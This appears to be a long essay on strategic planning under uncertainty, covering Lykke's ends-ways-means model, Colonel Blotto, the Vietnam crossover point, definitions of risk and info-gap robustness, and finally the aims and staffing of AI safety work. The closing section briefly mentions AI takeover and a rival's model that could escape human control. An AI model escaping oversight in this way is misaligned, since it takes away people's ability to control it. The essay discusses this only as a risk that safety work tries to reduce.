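Blanken (2012), in *Reconciling Strategic Studies…with Itself*, distinguishes uncertainty due to chance, as with a slot machine, from "strategic uncertainty", where the outcome depends on the choices of several self-interested players, as in noughts and crosses. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who found it surprisingly common for defence analysts to forget that "the enemy too has preferences and choices".

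### A formula for a contest

Protecting a port is rarely a matter of yes or no. A simple formula for contests gives one side's chance of winning as

A / (A + B)

where A is its own strength and B is the opponent's. If the navy and the raiders each have 24 ships, the navy's chance is 24/48, or 50 per cent. If the navy adds 16 ships, its chance rises to 40/64, or 62.5 per cent. If the raiders then add 16 as well, it returns to 40/80, or 50 per cent. Both sides have paid for 16 ships, and neither is more likely to win than before.

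Under the formula, the navy needs three times the raiders' strength, or 72 ships against 24, to win three times out of four. To keep those odds, it must add three ships for every one the raiders add. The more certain the navy wants to be of winning, the fewer ships the raiders need to add to upset its plan.

The formula leaves out a great deal. It ignores ways, so a well-led fleet has the same chance as a badly led one of the same size. Every ship takes part in a single battle, and ships cost nothing, although a poor opponent might go bankrupt trying to match the navy. The formula also makes each side's chance proportional to its share of the ships. Economists often raise A and B to a power, so that a lead in numbers can affect the chances more or less strongly. With squares, 40 ships against 24 have a chance of 1,600/2,176, or about 74 per cent. A planner would seldom know which exponent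 suits a particular war, but equal fleets have an even chance with any of them.

In the formula, the navy's chance depends on the opponent as well as on A, and Elkus has this dependence in mind when he calls strategy relational. He prefers to think of a strategy as a hunch about how to create or exploit an asymmetry, with results that nobody can know in advance. He recommends testing such hunches in wargames and computer simulations against opponents who learn and adapt.

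### Colonel Blotto

An opponent can also defeat a plan without building anything, if he knows how the planner has divided the available forces. In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel described the problem as a game, later named Colonel Blotto. Two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields, and neither sees the other's division beforehand. The commander who sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game.

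Suppose there are three ports and each side has 12 ships. If the navy puts 4 at each port and the raiders find out, they can send 6 to each of two ports and win both. Any other fixed division has the same weakness. The navy's largest squadron must have at least 4 ships, which leaves at most 8 for the other two ports. Raiders who know the plan can ignore the largest squadron and outnumber each of the others by one ship. This takes at most 10 ships, so they can win two ports even with a smaller fleet than the navy's.

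The remedy is to be unpredictable. In the example of the coast with 10 ports, the navy could give full patrols to 6 before the raiders' build-up. If it always guards the same 6, the raiders will go to the other 4 and never meet a patrol. If it picks 6 ports at random each week and the raiders can't discover which, they will meet a full patrol 60 per cent of the time wherever they go.

This new way needs no extra ships, but it is better than fixed patrols only because the raiders choose their targets deliberately. If they chose ports at random, fixed patrols would also meet them 60 per cent of the time. The navy does change its end slightly, from guaranteed protection for six towns to probable protection for all ten. The scheme fails if the raiders have spies or are willing to gamble on a 40 per cent chance of an undefended harbour.

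For Blanken, the point of randomising is to make the enemy uncertain, and he doesn't expect generals to actually toss coins. A commander can also create uncertainty by deception. Before D-Day the Allies kept the Germans unsure whether the landing would come at Calais or Normandy, so the Germans fortified both and held back armoured reserves. At Kursk in 1943, by contrast, the Germans lost after attacking where and how the Soviets expected.

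### Luttwak's bad road

The strategist Edward Luttwak has built a theory on surprise. He imagines an army that can advance by a good road or by a narrow, winding and unpaved one. In a passage that Blanken quotes, he writes that only in war would anyone consider the second road. There "a bad road can be good precisely because it is bad", since the enemy may have left it undefended.

In an invented example, the good road takes 2 days and the bad road takes 3. The defenders can block only one road, and a block adds 5 days to the journey along it. The table shows how many days the army needs.

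| | Defenders on the good road | Defenders on the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Army takes the good road | 7 | 2 |
| Army takes the bad road | 3 | 8 |

A planner who ignored the enemy would always take the good road. Defenders who expected that would block it, and the journey would take 7 days. The army does best by choosing each road half the time. Its journey then averages 5 days whatever the defenders do: (7 + 3)/2 if they block the good road and (2 + 8)/2 if they block the bad one.

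Luttwak's critics have called his argument a "trivial wordgame". J. Boone Bartholomees, who edited the War College guide, objects that a completely paradoxical war could not be studied, and that much of war, including its paradoxes, is very logical. The example supports Bartholomees, since it needs only ordinary arithmetic once the table includes the defenders' choices.

Blanken accepts Luttwak's insight but argues that a planner should first discard any option that is worse than another whatever the enemy does, and keep the enemy guessing only among the rest. If the bad road took 9 days even when undefended, the army would never take it, because the good road takes 7 at worst. In practice a staff can usually only rank outcomes, not measure them, so it can identify the options to discard but can't calculate how often to use each of the others.

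### Schelling and the shared loss

Luttwak's army gains exactly what the defenders lose, but the economist Thomas Schelling studied conflicts in which both sides can lose. In the contest between the fleets, each side has an even chance whether both have 24 ships or both have 40, but reaching 40 requires each to build 16 more. Each would like to build while the other does not, but both would be better off if neither built than if both did. Schelling therefore treated most conflicts as bargaining, and strategy as "the exploitation of potential force". The navy can change what the raiders do by making a threat or a promise, without firing a shot.

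Thomaz Guedes da Costa sets this view against Lykke's in a chapter of *Teaching Strategy* (Marcella, ed., 2010). He finds that "Lykke's Balance" dominates the American defence establishment, while "Schelling's Exploitation", in which the value of a decision depends on what others decide, is more common in business. He asks whether officers who learn to balance an equation will focus mainly on using their own resources efficiently and think too little about the other players. He offers no evidence from classrooms that they do, but the worry fits a remark he takes from the political scientist Richard Betts, that a country with overwhelming power can get by with thinking less about its opponent, because attrition may be enough if it can bear the losses.

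### The crossover point in Vietnam

Colonel Denis Drew raised a similar difficulty at the 1987 Senate hearing. According to Webb, he argued that Lykke's model omitted the kind of war being fought, which "influences all three of the elements of strategy". A revolutionary war might need special training, different equipment and political coordination down to the battlefield. Webb thinks Drew's main complaint was that the model left out any understanding of the enemy, especially one fighting a total war while the United States fought a limited one.

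The United States had faced such an enemy in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland, its commander there, aimed to inflict losses faster than the communist forces could replace them. Officials called the point where this began to happen the "crossover point". In terms of the stool, the end was to make the enemy stop fighting or negotiate, the way was attrition, and the means required were enough troops to pass the crossover point and stay beyond it.

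Early in 1967 the figures looked encouraging. The number of American and other foreign combat battalions had grown from 45 to 102 during the previous year, and estimates of enemy losses were rising sharply. Robert Komer of the White House staff suspected that the crossover had already happened, according to *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Westmoreland came to believe that his forces had reached the crossover in March, the month he asked for more troops.

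President Lyndon Johnson was less sure. *Crossover Points* recounts that he asked Westmoreland, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?" and wanted to know where it would end. *Annex 2.15* traces the question to official notes of 27 April 1967. Johnson was asking, in effect, whether r might be 1. Westmoreland replied that a little over two more divisions would win the war, though it might take three years or longer. Those divisions would bring the American force to 565,000, and another 100,000 troops might shorten the war by a year.

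Civilian analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, under Alain Enthoven, had meanwhile projected how the extra troops would affect weekly enemy losses from all causes. The table gives their projections, as recorded in the Pentagon Papers.

| | Approved force | "Minimum essential" request | "Optimum" request |
|---|---|---|---|
| US troops in South Vietnam | 482,600 | 558,900 | 676,400 |
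| Enemy losses at the peak rate of early 1967 | 3,188 | 3,404 | 3,696 |
| Enemy losses at the average rate of 1966 | 2,121 | 2,265 | 2,460 |
| Losses the enemy could replace indefinitely | 3,265 | 3,265 | 3,265 |

At the average rate, even the largest force fell well short of the crossover point. At the peak rate, the two requested forces would pass it by 139 and 431 a week, but the analysts calculated that even at 431 a week, eliminating the enemy would take more than ten years. The largest force had 40 per cent more American troops than the approved one but raised projected enemy losses by only 16 per cent. Westmoreland's own headquarters accepted the figure of 3,265, so the two sides agreed on how fast the enemy could find new soldiers.

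These projections rested on an assumption that favoured Westmoreland, namely that the enemy had no control over its losses. The office tested it on 56 fights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, for which it had reliable and detailed accounts. A memorandum to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, dated 4 May 1967, reported how they had begun:

| How the fight began | Fights |
|---|---|
| Enemy attacked US troops as they landed | 7 |
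| Enemy attacked a fixed US position | 17 |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving US unit | 13 |
| US unit was surprised by a dug-in enemy | 7 |
| US unit attacked a dug-in enemy it knew about | 3 |
| US unit ambushed a moving enemy | 5 |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 |

The analysts judged that the enemy had knowingly chosen to stand and fight in 47 of the 56 fights, or 84 per cent (the first five rows). In 44 of the 56, almost four-fifths, the enemy also had the advantage of surprise.

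An enemy that decides when to fight can offset reinforcements by fighting less often. Suppose it fights 20 times a week and loses 100 soldiers each time, for a total of 2,000. If American reinforcements raise its losses to 125 per fight, it can keep the total at 2,000 by fighting 16 times. Enthoven's office thought the enemy could hold its losses to about that figure "regardless of our force levels or operations". If so, no number of troops would have been enough for a strategy of attrition to reach the crossover point.

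The sample was small, and fights with good records may not have been typical. An army study of other battles, from late 1965 and early 1966, gives the finding some support, since the enemy started 88 per cent of them. But starting a fight didn't necessarily let the enemy control its losses. Those losses ran well above 2,000 a week in early 1967, so the communist commanders either accepted them or failed to prevent them. An enemy that stays hidden to save its soldiers also gives up some chances to win. Enthoven thought the troops already in Vietnam could provide an "umbrella" against large enemy units. His evidence is strong against sending more troops to increase attrition, but it doesn't show that the existing force was useless.

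Washington settled on a compromise that a heading in the Pentagon Papers calls "Slightly More of the Same". In January 1968 the communists launched the Tet Offensive, at a time and in places they chose. *Week of June 22*, a history page for the war's fiftieth anniversary, reports that the offensive convinced much of the American public that the strategy was not bringing peace closer. It also reports that many scholars blame the strategy's failure on the communists' advantages in manpower and motivation. Gregory Escobar, a US Army major, argues in a staff college thesis that attrition made the countryside less secure and alienated the South Vietnamese, whose support the government in Saigon needed. The two accounts are compatible, but in Escobar's, attrition would have failed even if the enemy had been unable to control its losses.

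### Reducing the threat

If the raiders agree to scrap their new ships, each port again needs 4 ships instead of 6. The requirement for 6 ports drops from 36 to 24, and the gap disappears without the navy buying a ship, changing its patrols or giving up a port. Scaling back ends, changing ways and adding means all alter the planner's own side, so it isn't obvious how to classify this remedy.

At the 1987 hearing, Gregory Foster of the National Defense University gave a reason planners might overlook it. Lykke treated military strategy as a separate part of national strategy. Foster replied that strategy in the modern era could only mean grand strategy, which directs all of a nation's power together. Webb reports that Foster thought Lykke's version worked only in wars where the other instruments were "adjuncts to military operations". An admiral who follows Lykke's division would treat a treaty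 with the raiders as good luck, because negotiating it is outside the admiral's job.

For the government, negotiation is a way and diplomats are among the means, so reducing the threat is best classed as a change of ways at the national level. It often involves another remedy too, because the raiders will want something in return. If the navy gives up a disputed fishing ground to get the treaty, the government has also scaled back an end.

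Unlike a better patrol pattern, a treaty lasts only as long as the opponent keeps to it. If the raiders broke the treaty and could rebuild their fleet in one year, while the navy's shipyard needed three years to deliver its first ships, the ports would be exposed for at least two years. The government can reduce that danger by insisting on inspections or keeping some ships in reserve.

In 1943 the columnist Walter Lippmann included such a reserve in his definition of foreign policy, writing that a nation must balance its commitments and its power "with a comfortable surplus of power in reserve". A navy with 12 spare ships would have been ready for the raiders' build-up, but the formula for Θ counted such a surplus as risk.

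Lippmann's history of the United States, as summarised by Huntington (1987) in *Coping with the Lippmann Gap*, also shows a threat being reduced. Lippmann argued that American foreign policy was insolvent from 1789 to 1823, with more commitments than power. It then became solvent because the country limited its commitments to the western hemisphere and relied on an understanding with Britain and on the British fleet. British troops had burned Washington in 1814, so the understanding both removed a dangerous opponent and supplied a navy. Because the United States was also limiting its ends, it is impossible to say how much of the gap diplomacy closed.

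### The estimate of the situation

Lykke did leave room for the opponent. He told the Senate that a way is the course of action a commander accepts after an "estimate of the strategic situation". When American staffs make such an estimate, they test each of their own courses of action against those open to the enemy. On this reading, the figure of 4 ships per port already accounted for the raiders. When the raiders build a stronger fleet, the staff raises the figure to 6, the ends, ways and means no longer balance, and the planner looks for a remedy. Blanken also considers his own method compatible with Lykke's model. The ways are the options open to each player, knowledge of means and risk helps the staff predict the result of each pair of options, and the ends determine how much political leaders value each result.

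This answers the objection that the model leaves out the enemy. It also works well enough in practice when an opponent changes slowly and for its own reasons, because a staff that repeats its estimate every year will notice changes, such as new ships, in time to respond.

It works less well when the opponent is reacting to the remedy. Suppose r is 0.5. The staff finds a gap of 12 ships and orders 12. The raiders respond, so the next estimate shows a gap of 6, and after the navy orders 6 more, the gap is 3. Each estimate is correct when the staff makes it, but the order is too small because the raiders then respond to it. The orders add up towards 24, the number in the table at the start, but the navy remains short of ships throughout. If r is 1, each new estimate shows the same gap of 12, however many ships the navy has bought. If the staff had estimated the raiders' response as well as their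 strength, it could have ordered 24 ships at once in the first case and tried random patrols or a treaty instead in the second.

A staff using the stool can do this, but nothing in the model prompts it to, and Vietnam suggests that knowing the facts is not enough. In October 1965 General William DePuy, one of Westmoreland's officers, said in a briefing that the more often search-and-destroy operations succeeded, the less often the enemy would stand and fight. Westmoreland's headquarters had admitted to McNamara that the enemy could refuse battle. Yet according to the memorandum of May 1967, this "played no role" in the headquarters' analysis of how many troops it needed. Enthoven's analysts compared troops with losses much as the generals did, but they also asked how often the enemy would choose to fight.

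## Uncertainty that rebalancing does not remove

A balanced plan can fail even if the raiders never react to the navy. Suppose the navy assigns its 24 ships to protect 6 ports because exercises in clear weather showed that each port needs 4. In fog, each port needs 5, so the navy needs 6 × 5 = 30 ships and has been 6 short since it adopted the plan. *Residual risk* is the chance of failure that remains when ends, ways and means match on paper. Lykke's definition leaves it out because it counts only the imbalance among the three.

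### Rival definitions of risk

The US Joint Staff defines risk as the probability and consequences of a harmful event, which is close to the word's everyday meaning. *Risk* (Hoffman, 2025) describes how staff officers apply this definition by placing each danger on a grid of likelihood and severity and grading it low, moderate, significant or high. Under this definition, a shortage of ships matters only because it makes the loss of a port more likely or more harmful.

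Some senior military schools, including the National War College in Washington, teach students to look for two kinds of risk. Risk *to* a strategy is anything that could stop it from working, such as a false assumption. Risk *from* a strategy is harm it may cause, for instance by taking forces away from another region. Hoffman thinks this distinction suits national decisions better than the usual military one between risk to the mission and risk to the force.

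A commentator in RealClearWire's *On the 2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) makes a similar distinction, and complains that the White House did not address risk at all. The commentator can excuse officials who leave out the risk of missing an objective, since including it "can be more self-serving than useful". An admiral who wants more ships, for example, has a good reason to warn that he will fail without them. But the commentator would have liked to know that the president had considered the dangers of pursuing the strategy itself.

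In *Rethinking Risk in Defense*, Mazarr (2015), a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, proposes no longer using "risk" for the imbalance Lykke described. He found that some officials used the word to mean a gap between ends and means, while others meant enemy threats or the dangers their own plans would create. He would call the gap "sufficiency" and the enemy "threat", and keep "risk" for "things that could go wrong through the implementation of alternative strategies". He argues that the worst disasters, from the Bay of Pigs to the collapse of Enron, tend to happen because leaders refuse to take seriously the possible consequences of their favoured plan.

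Here is how each definition would describe the plan to protect 6 ports with 24 ships and give up the other 4:

| Definition | What a planner would report |
|---|---|
| Lykke's tilt | no risk, because 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Joint Staff | perhaps a 15 per cent chance that a raid on a protected port succeeds, and the trade that would be lost |
| Risk to the strategy | fog, sickness among the crews, or a need for more than 4 ships per port |
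| Risk from the strategy | abandoned towns make deals with the raiders; merchants crowd into six harbours, so one raid destroys more cargo |
| Mazarr | sufficiency: enough ships; threat: the raiders; risk: whatever could go wrong because the navy chose this plan |

If the navy tried to protect all 10 ports with the same 24 ships, Lykke would see a large tilt and Mazarr would say that the ships were insufficient. Mazarr's vocabulary is clearer because it separates the shortage of ships from the harm it might cause. But 24 ships are "sufficient" for 6 ports only if the estimate of 4 per port is right, and a minister who reads that word may not ask what the estimate is based on.

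Hoffman's own definition is wider than any of these, covering harmful events as well as flawed assumptions, blind spots and bureaucratic preferences. That breadth helps a staff see where to look, but it uses one word for both harm and its causes, the habit Mazarr wants to break.

### Frank Knight and the missing probabilities

The Joint Staff's definition requires a probability, and sometimes nobody has one. The American economist Frank Knight based *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) on the distinction between "risk", which people can measure by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting what happened in many similar cases, and "uncertainty", which arises in situations too unusual to group with others. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly how many will, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who opens the first business of its kind has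 no similar cases from which to estimate the odds.

Suppose raiders have made 200 attacks on ports patrolled by 4 ships and got through in 30 of them. The navy can then estimate the risk of a raid getting through at 15 per cent. If the raiders switch from sail to steam, those 200 raids are a poor guide to the next one, but the staff may well keep reporting 15 per cent.

Later writers call such a situation *deep uncertainty*, meaning that nobody can give defensible probabilities for what may happen. Ben-Haim (2012), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, describes severe uncertainty as a lack of information, a deficiency of understanding or the potential for surprise. More data would fix only the lack of information.

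Mazarr draws his warning from the banks that failed in the financial crisis, whose risk officers gave directors exact figures, such as a 5 per cent chance of losing more than a quarter of the firm's capital within a year. The models behind such figures contained assumptions about subprime mortgages that the people in charge were seldom told about. Mazarr would use statistical methods for questions that suit them, such as the cost of military personnel, but only very cautiously for a question like whether to invade Syria.

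Many decision theorists reject Knight's distinction because anyone can name the odds at which they would bet on a port holding out against steamships, and those odds are a probability. Writing them down may help a planner who has to choose. But a colleague with the same information may name very different odds, and no record exists to settle the disagreement.

This uncertainty limits all three remedies, because each relies on estimates. If each port really needs 5 ships, scaling back to 6 ports leaves the navy 6 ships short. Buying 16 more ships to cover all 10 ports gives it 40 when it needs 50. A new patrol pattern would rest on new estimates, which could also be wrong.

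### Iraq, Abbottabad and Kabul

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave the White House a list of 29 problems that might follow. Pentagon staff had compiled it to help President Bush appreciate how uncertain the undertaking was. According to Hoffman, the administration never seriously considered the list. Bush remained focused on the one risk he would not accept, that Saddam Hussein might possess weapons of mass destruction and share them. Britain's official inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, found that ministers and officials had never commissioned a systematic evaluation of the options and their risks.

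According to Yarger (2006) in *Strategic Theory for the 21st Century*, the plan also assumed that defeating Iraq's forces would lead directly to its other two objectives, removing Saddam and establishing a democratic government. The invasion force was large enough to defeat the army and remove Saddam, so if the assumption had been true, ends, ways and means might have matched. The assumption was false, and four years later the United States was still looking for the troops and methods needed to establish a democratic government.

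Hoffman's example of good practice is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan on 2 May 2011. Intelligence agencies suspected, but could not confirm, that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, more than 160 miles inside the country. President Obama's National Security Council held the first of five meetings on 14 March and started with seven options. One was a strike by B-2 bombers, which Obama set aside because it might kill many civilians. Another was to drop a small bomb from a drone on a man who walked in the garden. Neither would have confirmed who had died or left much intelligence to collect. The CIA also asked a "red team", a group whose job is to challenge a conclusion, to review the evidence independently, and Obama read its analysis.

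The assault team rehearsed on a mock-up of the compound in April. Obama worried that Pakistani troops might respond, since a garrison was four miles away, so Admiral William McRaven added air support and reinforcements. Hoffman points out that these additions made detection more likely and raised the political stakes of a firefight, and that the public record shows no discussion of either danger. On the night, one helicopter crash-landed in the compound, and a reserve helicopter helped carry the team out.

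Robert Gates, by then the defense secretary, worried instead that an angry Pakistani government might close the route that carried over half of American fuel and supplies for Afghanistan. Hoffman classes this as a risk *to* the strategy, meaning the war in Afghanistan, but for anyone planning the raid it was a risk *from* the raid. As with ends and ways, a planner has to specify the level of strategy before applying these labels.

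In the third case, the main error was about timing. On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that American forces would leave Afghanistan. Most analysts expected the Afghan army to collapse but were unsure when.

| | Date of collapse |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' consensus | in 12 to 24 months |
| General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | around late November 2021 |
| What happened | mid-August 2021, four months after the announcement |

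The United States had withdrawn its advisers, closed airfields, limited its air strikes and removed the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft. Hoffman argues that this weakened the Afghan army's resolve. Without advisers in the lower ranks, the intelligence agencies also could no longer check the army's cohesion. The withdrawal therefore shortened the period the agencies were trying to estimate and made their estimate harder to correct.

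Central Command had planned for about 150,000 possible evacuees, and the evacuation brought out 124,000 people in ten days. The State Department, which wanted to keep its embassy open, had prepared so little that the officials it sent to help found no plans to work from. An attack by the local branch of Islamic State was well anticipated, but its suicide bomber still killed more than 170 Afghans and 13 American service members at the airport.

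Hoffman concludes that leaders need structured debate about risk, but his cases support this only moderately because he already knew how each had ended when he judged the process. If the compound had been empty, the same five meetings might have become an example of recklessness. Officials in Washington also held dozens of high-level meetings, rehearsals and tabletop exercises before Kabul fell, so too little deliberation can't fully explain the failure. The cases better support his claim that the greatest dangers are usually foreseeable. People had listed the problems in Iraq and expected the bomb in Kabul. Knightian uncertainty applied to the likelihood and timing of these events, but it did little to justify having no plan for them.

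### How wrong an estimate can be

Officials in the summer of 2021 could have asked how early the Afghan army would have to collapse for their evacuation plans to fail. A plan that would be ready in late November would work only if Milley's estimate was right or too pessimistic. This is a question about *robustness*, or how wrong the planner's estimates can be before the plan fails. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* evaluates any design in the same way, by how much the data and models can err while the result is still adequate.

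*Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making* (Ben-Haim, 2015), published in the War College's journal, explains the approach. Planners first identify their critical goals, the outcomes they must achieve for the result to be acceptable. They then choose the decision that achieves those goals "over the widest range of surprise". "Info-gap" refers to the gap between what planners know and what they need to know, which is distinct from a gap between ends, ways and means.

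For the ports, the calculation has four steps.

1. Take the best estimate of the need, which is 4 ships per port.
2. Let the true need differ from it by up to a fraction h, so that it may be as high as 4 × (1 + h).
3. State what success requires. If the navy covers N ports, N times the need must be no more than 24.
4. Find the largest h for which the plan still succeeds:

N × 4 × (1 + h) = 24, so h = 6/N − 1

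| Ports covered (N) | Highest need the plan tolerates | Margin above the estimate (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 ships per port | none; the plan fails even if the estimate is right |
| 6 | 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% |

The 6-port plan matches the ships to the requirement exactly, so it has no robustness. If the need is even slightly above 4, the patrols are too weak. A planner who balances ends, ways and means by promising as much as the means allow will always end up with a plan like this.

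The method doesn't always favour the plan that covers the fewest ports. The country in the example needs 5 working ports to feed itself, so covering 3 or 4 would miss the critical goal whatever the raiders did. Covering 5 or 6 would meet it if the estimate is right, and the 5-port plan would still meet it if the true need were 20 per cent above the estimate. Ben-Haim's rule would therefore have the navy leave the sixth port uncovered, even though the estimate implies that it has enough ships to cover it. If the goal is to keep an invader out of all 10 ports, no plan in the table meets it, and the navy needs another way or more ships.

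Ben-Haim also argues that robust decisions are sometimes good bets in terms of probability. In the ports example, the 5-port plan works at every level of need at which the 6-port plan works, and at some higher levels too. The planner can therefore know that the 5-port plan is at least as likely to keep the country fed, without knowing the true probabilities.

The mathematician Sniedovich, a critic of the method, compares it with two older principles. The first, from Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. Suppose the need could be any whole number from 1 to 8, and that a patrol that is too small protects nothing. The 6-port plan then has a 50 per cent chance of success, the 4-port plan 75 per cent and the 3-port plan 100 per cent. If the need could be anything up to 12, the chances drop to 33, 50 and 67 per cent, although the planner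 has learned nothing new about the raiders. In each case the average number of ports protected is the same for all three plans, 3 in the first and 2 in the second, so a navy that valued every port equally would have no basis for choosing among them.

Under the second principle, from the statistician Abraham Wald, the planner chooses the plan with the best worst case. That means covering 3 ports if the need can't exceed 8 but 2 if it might reach 12, so the choice depends on the worst case the planner is willing to consider.

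Info-gap requires neither equal odds nor a worst case, but it does require a starting estimate. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, a hostile web guide, calls the model "inherently local" because it works outwards from that estimate. If the 4 was a wild guess, a margin of 20 per cent around it offers little reassurance. The guide also calls info-gap Wald's method "in disguise", which Ben-Haim denies. The critics have a point about the mathematics, since info-gap checks the highest need within each range. There is still a practical difference for a planner, who can ask how high the need can go before the plan fails without knowing how high it could ever go.

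The objection about locality does little harm here, because covering fewer ports tolerates a higher need whatever the starting estimate. Comparing different ways is harder. The shared reserve, with two groups of 12 ships, can protect all 10 ports, but what it tolerates depends on how many ports in a group the raiders attack at once:

| Ports attacked at once in one group | Highest need the reserve can meet at each |
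|---|---|
| 1 | 8 ships |
| 2 | 4 ships |
| 3 | 3 ships |

The reserve copes far better than fixed patrols when one port needs many ships, and far worse when several raids happen at once. To call either way more robust, a planner has to decide how many extra ships needed at one port would be as big a surprise as one extra raid. There is no common scale for that comparison, just as there was none for ends, ways and means.

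### Reserves, hedges, reversible steps and early tests

Nobody can remove deep uncertainty, so planners also need measures that limit the damage when an estimate proves wrong. The three remedies aim to close a known gap, but planners may want these measures even when they know of no gap.

A *reserve* consists of means without a fixed task. The navy could cover 5 ports with 4 ships each and keep the other 4 at a central anchorage. If fog or a stronger raider doubles the need at one port, the reserve can meet it, provided it arrives in time. If the need rises to 5 at every port, the reserve is one ship short. Reserves therefore suit errors that appear in one place at a time, because an error in an assumption behind the whole plan can use them up at once.

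A *hedge* is a second course of action that would still help if the main one failed. The country could store grain inland, so that people could eat for some months if raiders closed the harbours. The grain costs money every year and is of little use if the patrols work. A good hedge must not depend on the assumption whose failure it protects against. Faster patrol ships would be a poor hedge against fog, because they couldn't find the raiders either. Planning for the Kabul evacuation was a hedge against the Afghan army's collapse, and it worked better for Central Command than for the State Department because only Central Command had prepared seriously.

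*Reversible steps* let a planner undo a decision. If the navy leaves a port but maintains its docks and keeps its pilots on the payroll, patrols can return within a week. Reversible steps also let the planner benefit from good surprises, which Technion considers alongside robustness. If each port turns out to need only 3 ships, 24 ships can protect 8 ports, but the navy benefits only if it can still use the ports it left. In Afghanistan, it was hard to reopen airfields and bring back contractors in the few weeks when it became clear that the army was failing.

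An *early test* checks an assumption before much depends on it. The navy could run one exercise in fog before assigning ships to all the ports. The exercise would take a few days and could show that the example's original plan of one ship per port was wrong. Hoffman wants planners to test every major strategic decision with a red-team review, a risk matrix and a "premortem", in which they imagine that the strategy has failed and explain why. A test is worthwhile only if a bad result could still change the decision. Rumsfeld's 29 problems would have served as a good premortem if anyone had been willing to delay or alter the invasion because of them.

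Planners who can't calculate robustness sometimes rate the qualities that contribute to it instead. Slides from Technion (2018) compare three options by their resilience, redundancy, flexibility, adaptiveness, margin of safety and comprehensiveness. The best option scores medium on four of these, high on adaptiveness and low on comprehensiveness, and receives an overall grade of medium to high. The grade looks generous, and the slides don't explain how it was derived from the six ratings. The list is still a useful reminder of what to look for, and the slides sensibly recommend combining the options.

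### Reserves as means, hedges as ways

Lykke's defenders can fit all of this into the stool. Reserve ships are means, and storing grain or running an exercise is a way. The end can include a margin, such as "protect 5 ports even if the need is 20 per cent higher than we think". The requirement is then 5 × 4.8 = 24 ships, which the navy has, so the stool is level with the precaution included. On this view, Lippmann's "comfortable surplus" is part of what the strategy requires rather than a surplus.

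Yarger, a follower of Lykke, holds that every strategy carries some risk, but he separates that risk from the three tests of a strategy. He writes that suitability, feasibility and acceptability are "really questions about the validity of the strategy, not risk". By that standard, promising 10 full patrols with 24 ships is an invalid strategy. To assess the risk of a valid one, Yarger has planners ask which assumptions they have made, what happens if any of them is wrong, and how they could modify the strategy and at what cost. These questions lead to hedges and reversible steps.

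This is a good defence of the stool as a way of organising a plan, but it considerably weakens Lykke's definition of risk. If risk remains in a valid and balanced strategy, the stool's tilt can't represent all of it. Yarger accepts this elsewhere in the monograph, where he defines risk as a balance among what is known, assumed and unknown, as well as the fit between objectives, concepts and resources, which is the only part of the definition that the stool shows.

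The defence also leaves the size of the margin unexplained. With an allowance of 20 per cent, the 5-port plan needs 24 ships and is balanced. With an allowance of 50 per cent, it needs 5 × 6 = 30, so a fleet of 24 is 6 ships short. The ends, ways and means do not determine that percentage, so the planner has to get it from exercises, history or a judgement about how little anyone knows. A staff can therefore always make its plan balance by assuming that its estimates are good.

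## Aims and resources in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. People who work on it can state their ends and count some of their means, but nobody knows how much work would keep a very capable AI system under human control. A navy, by contrast, can run exercises to find out roughly how many ships it needs to protect a port. Some researchers doubt that any known method would keep such an AI system under control.

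### What people in the field want to achieve

The broadest end is human survival. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, focuses on preventing an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he went back to lead the Alignment Research Center, where he thinks success would "cut takeover risk by a lot". Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says she wants to "durably reduce loss-of-control risk to an acceptable level".

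Others want to change the pace of development. Team Human, a public campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*, demands an international agreement to slow AI down, and some campaigners want a worldwide halt. More than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies have signed a more modest letter, quoted in *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

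A company can have a much narrower end. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its alignment team works to ensure that future models "remain helpful, honest, and harmless", according to the company's *Alignment* page.

Preventing extinction or a permanent takeover is a threshold end, because there is no useful halfway point. The probability of success, however, can be improved by small amounts. Christiano gives the example of his centre's work cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, and even a reduction that small is worth having when the loss would be so large. Planners who lack the resources for complete safety can therefore still aim to reduce the risk.

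Each extra month of a slowdown is useful, but a slowdown works only if enough participants join. An agreement that leaves out a leading developer may only change who builds the dangerous system first. Anthropic's end looks the easiest to achieve in part, because a model that lies less is an improvement whatever other companies do. But it has the same weakness as the slowdown as protection against a takeover, since a rival's model could still escape.

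### People and money

A 2025 count put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. The same author had counted 300 and 100 in 2022. He listed as many safety organisations as he could find and estimated each one's staff from web searches and an AI research tool. This method misses people who split their time between safety and other research, and looser definitions give a few thousand. Figures from inside AI companies are even scarcer, though one commenter on the count guessed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

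Nobody can give a complete total for philanthropy either, because some grants are not public. The table lists what several funders have given or plan to give, alongside the largest figure for AI development that concerns a single safety-minded company.

| Item | Amount | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 600 | 2025 | estimates for each organisation |
| Non-technical safety staff | 500 | 2025 | the same |
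| People finishing AI safety fellowships | 2,000 to 2,500 | 2026 | forecast |
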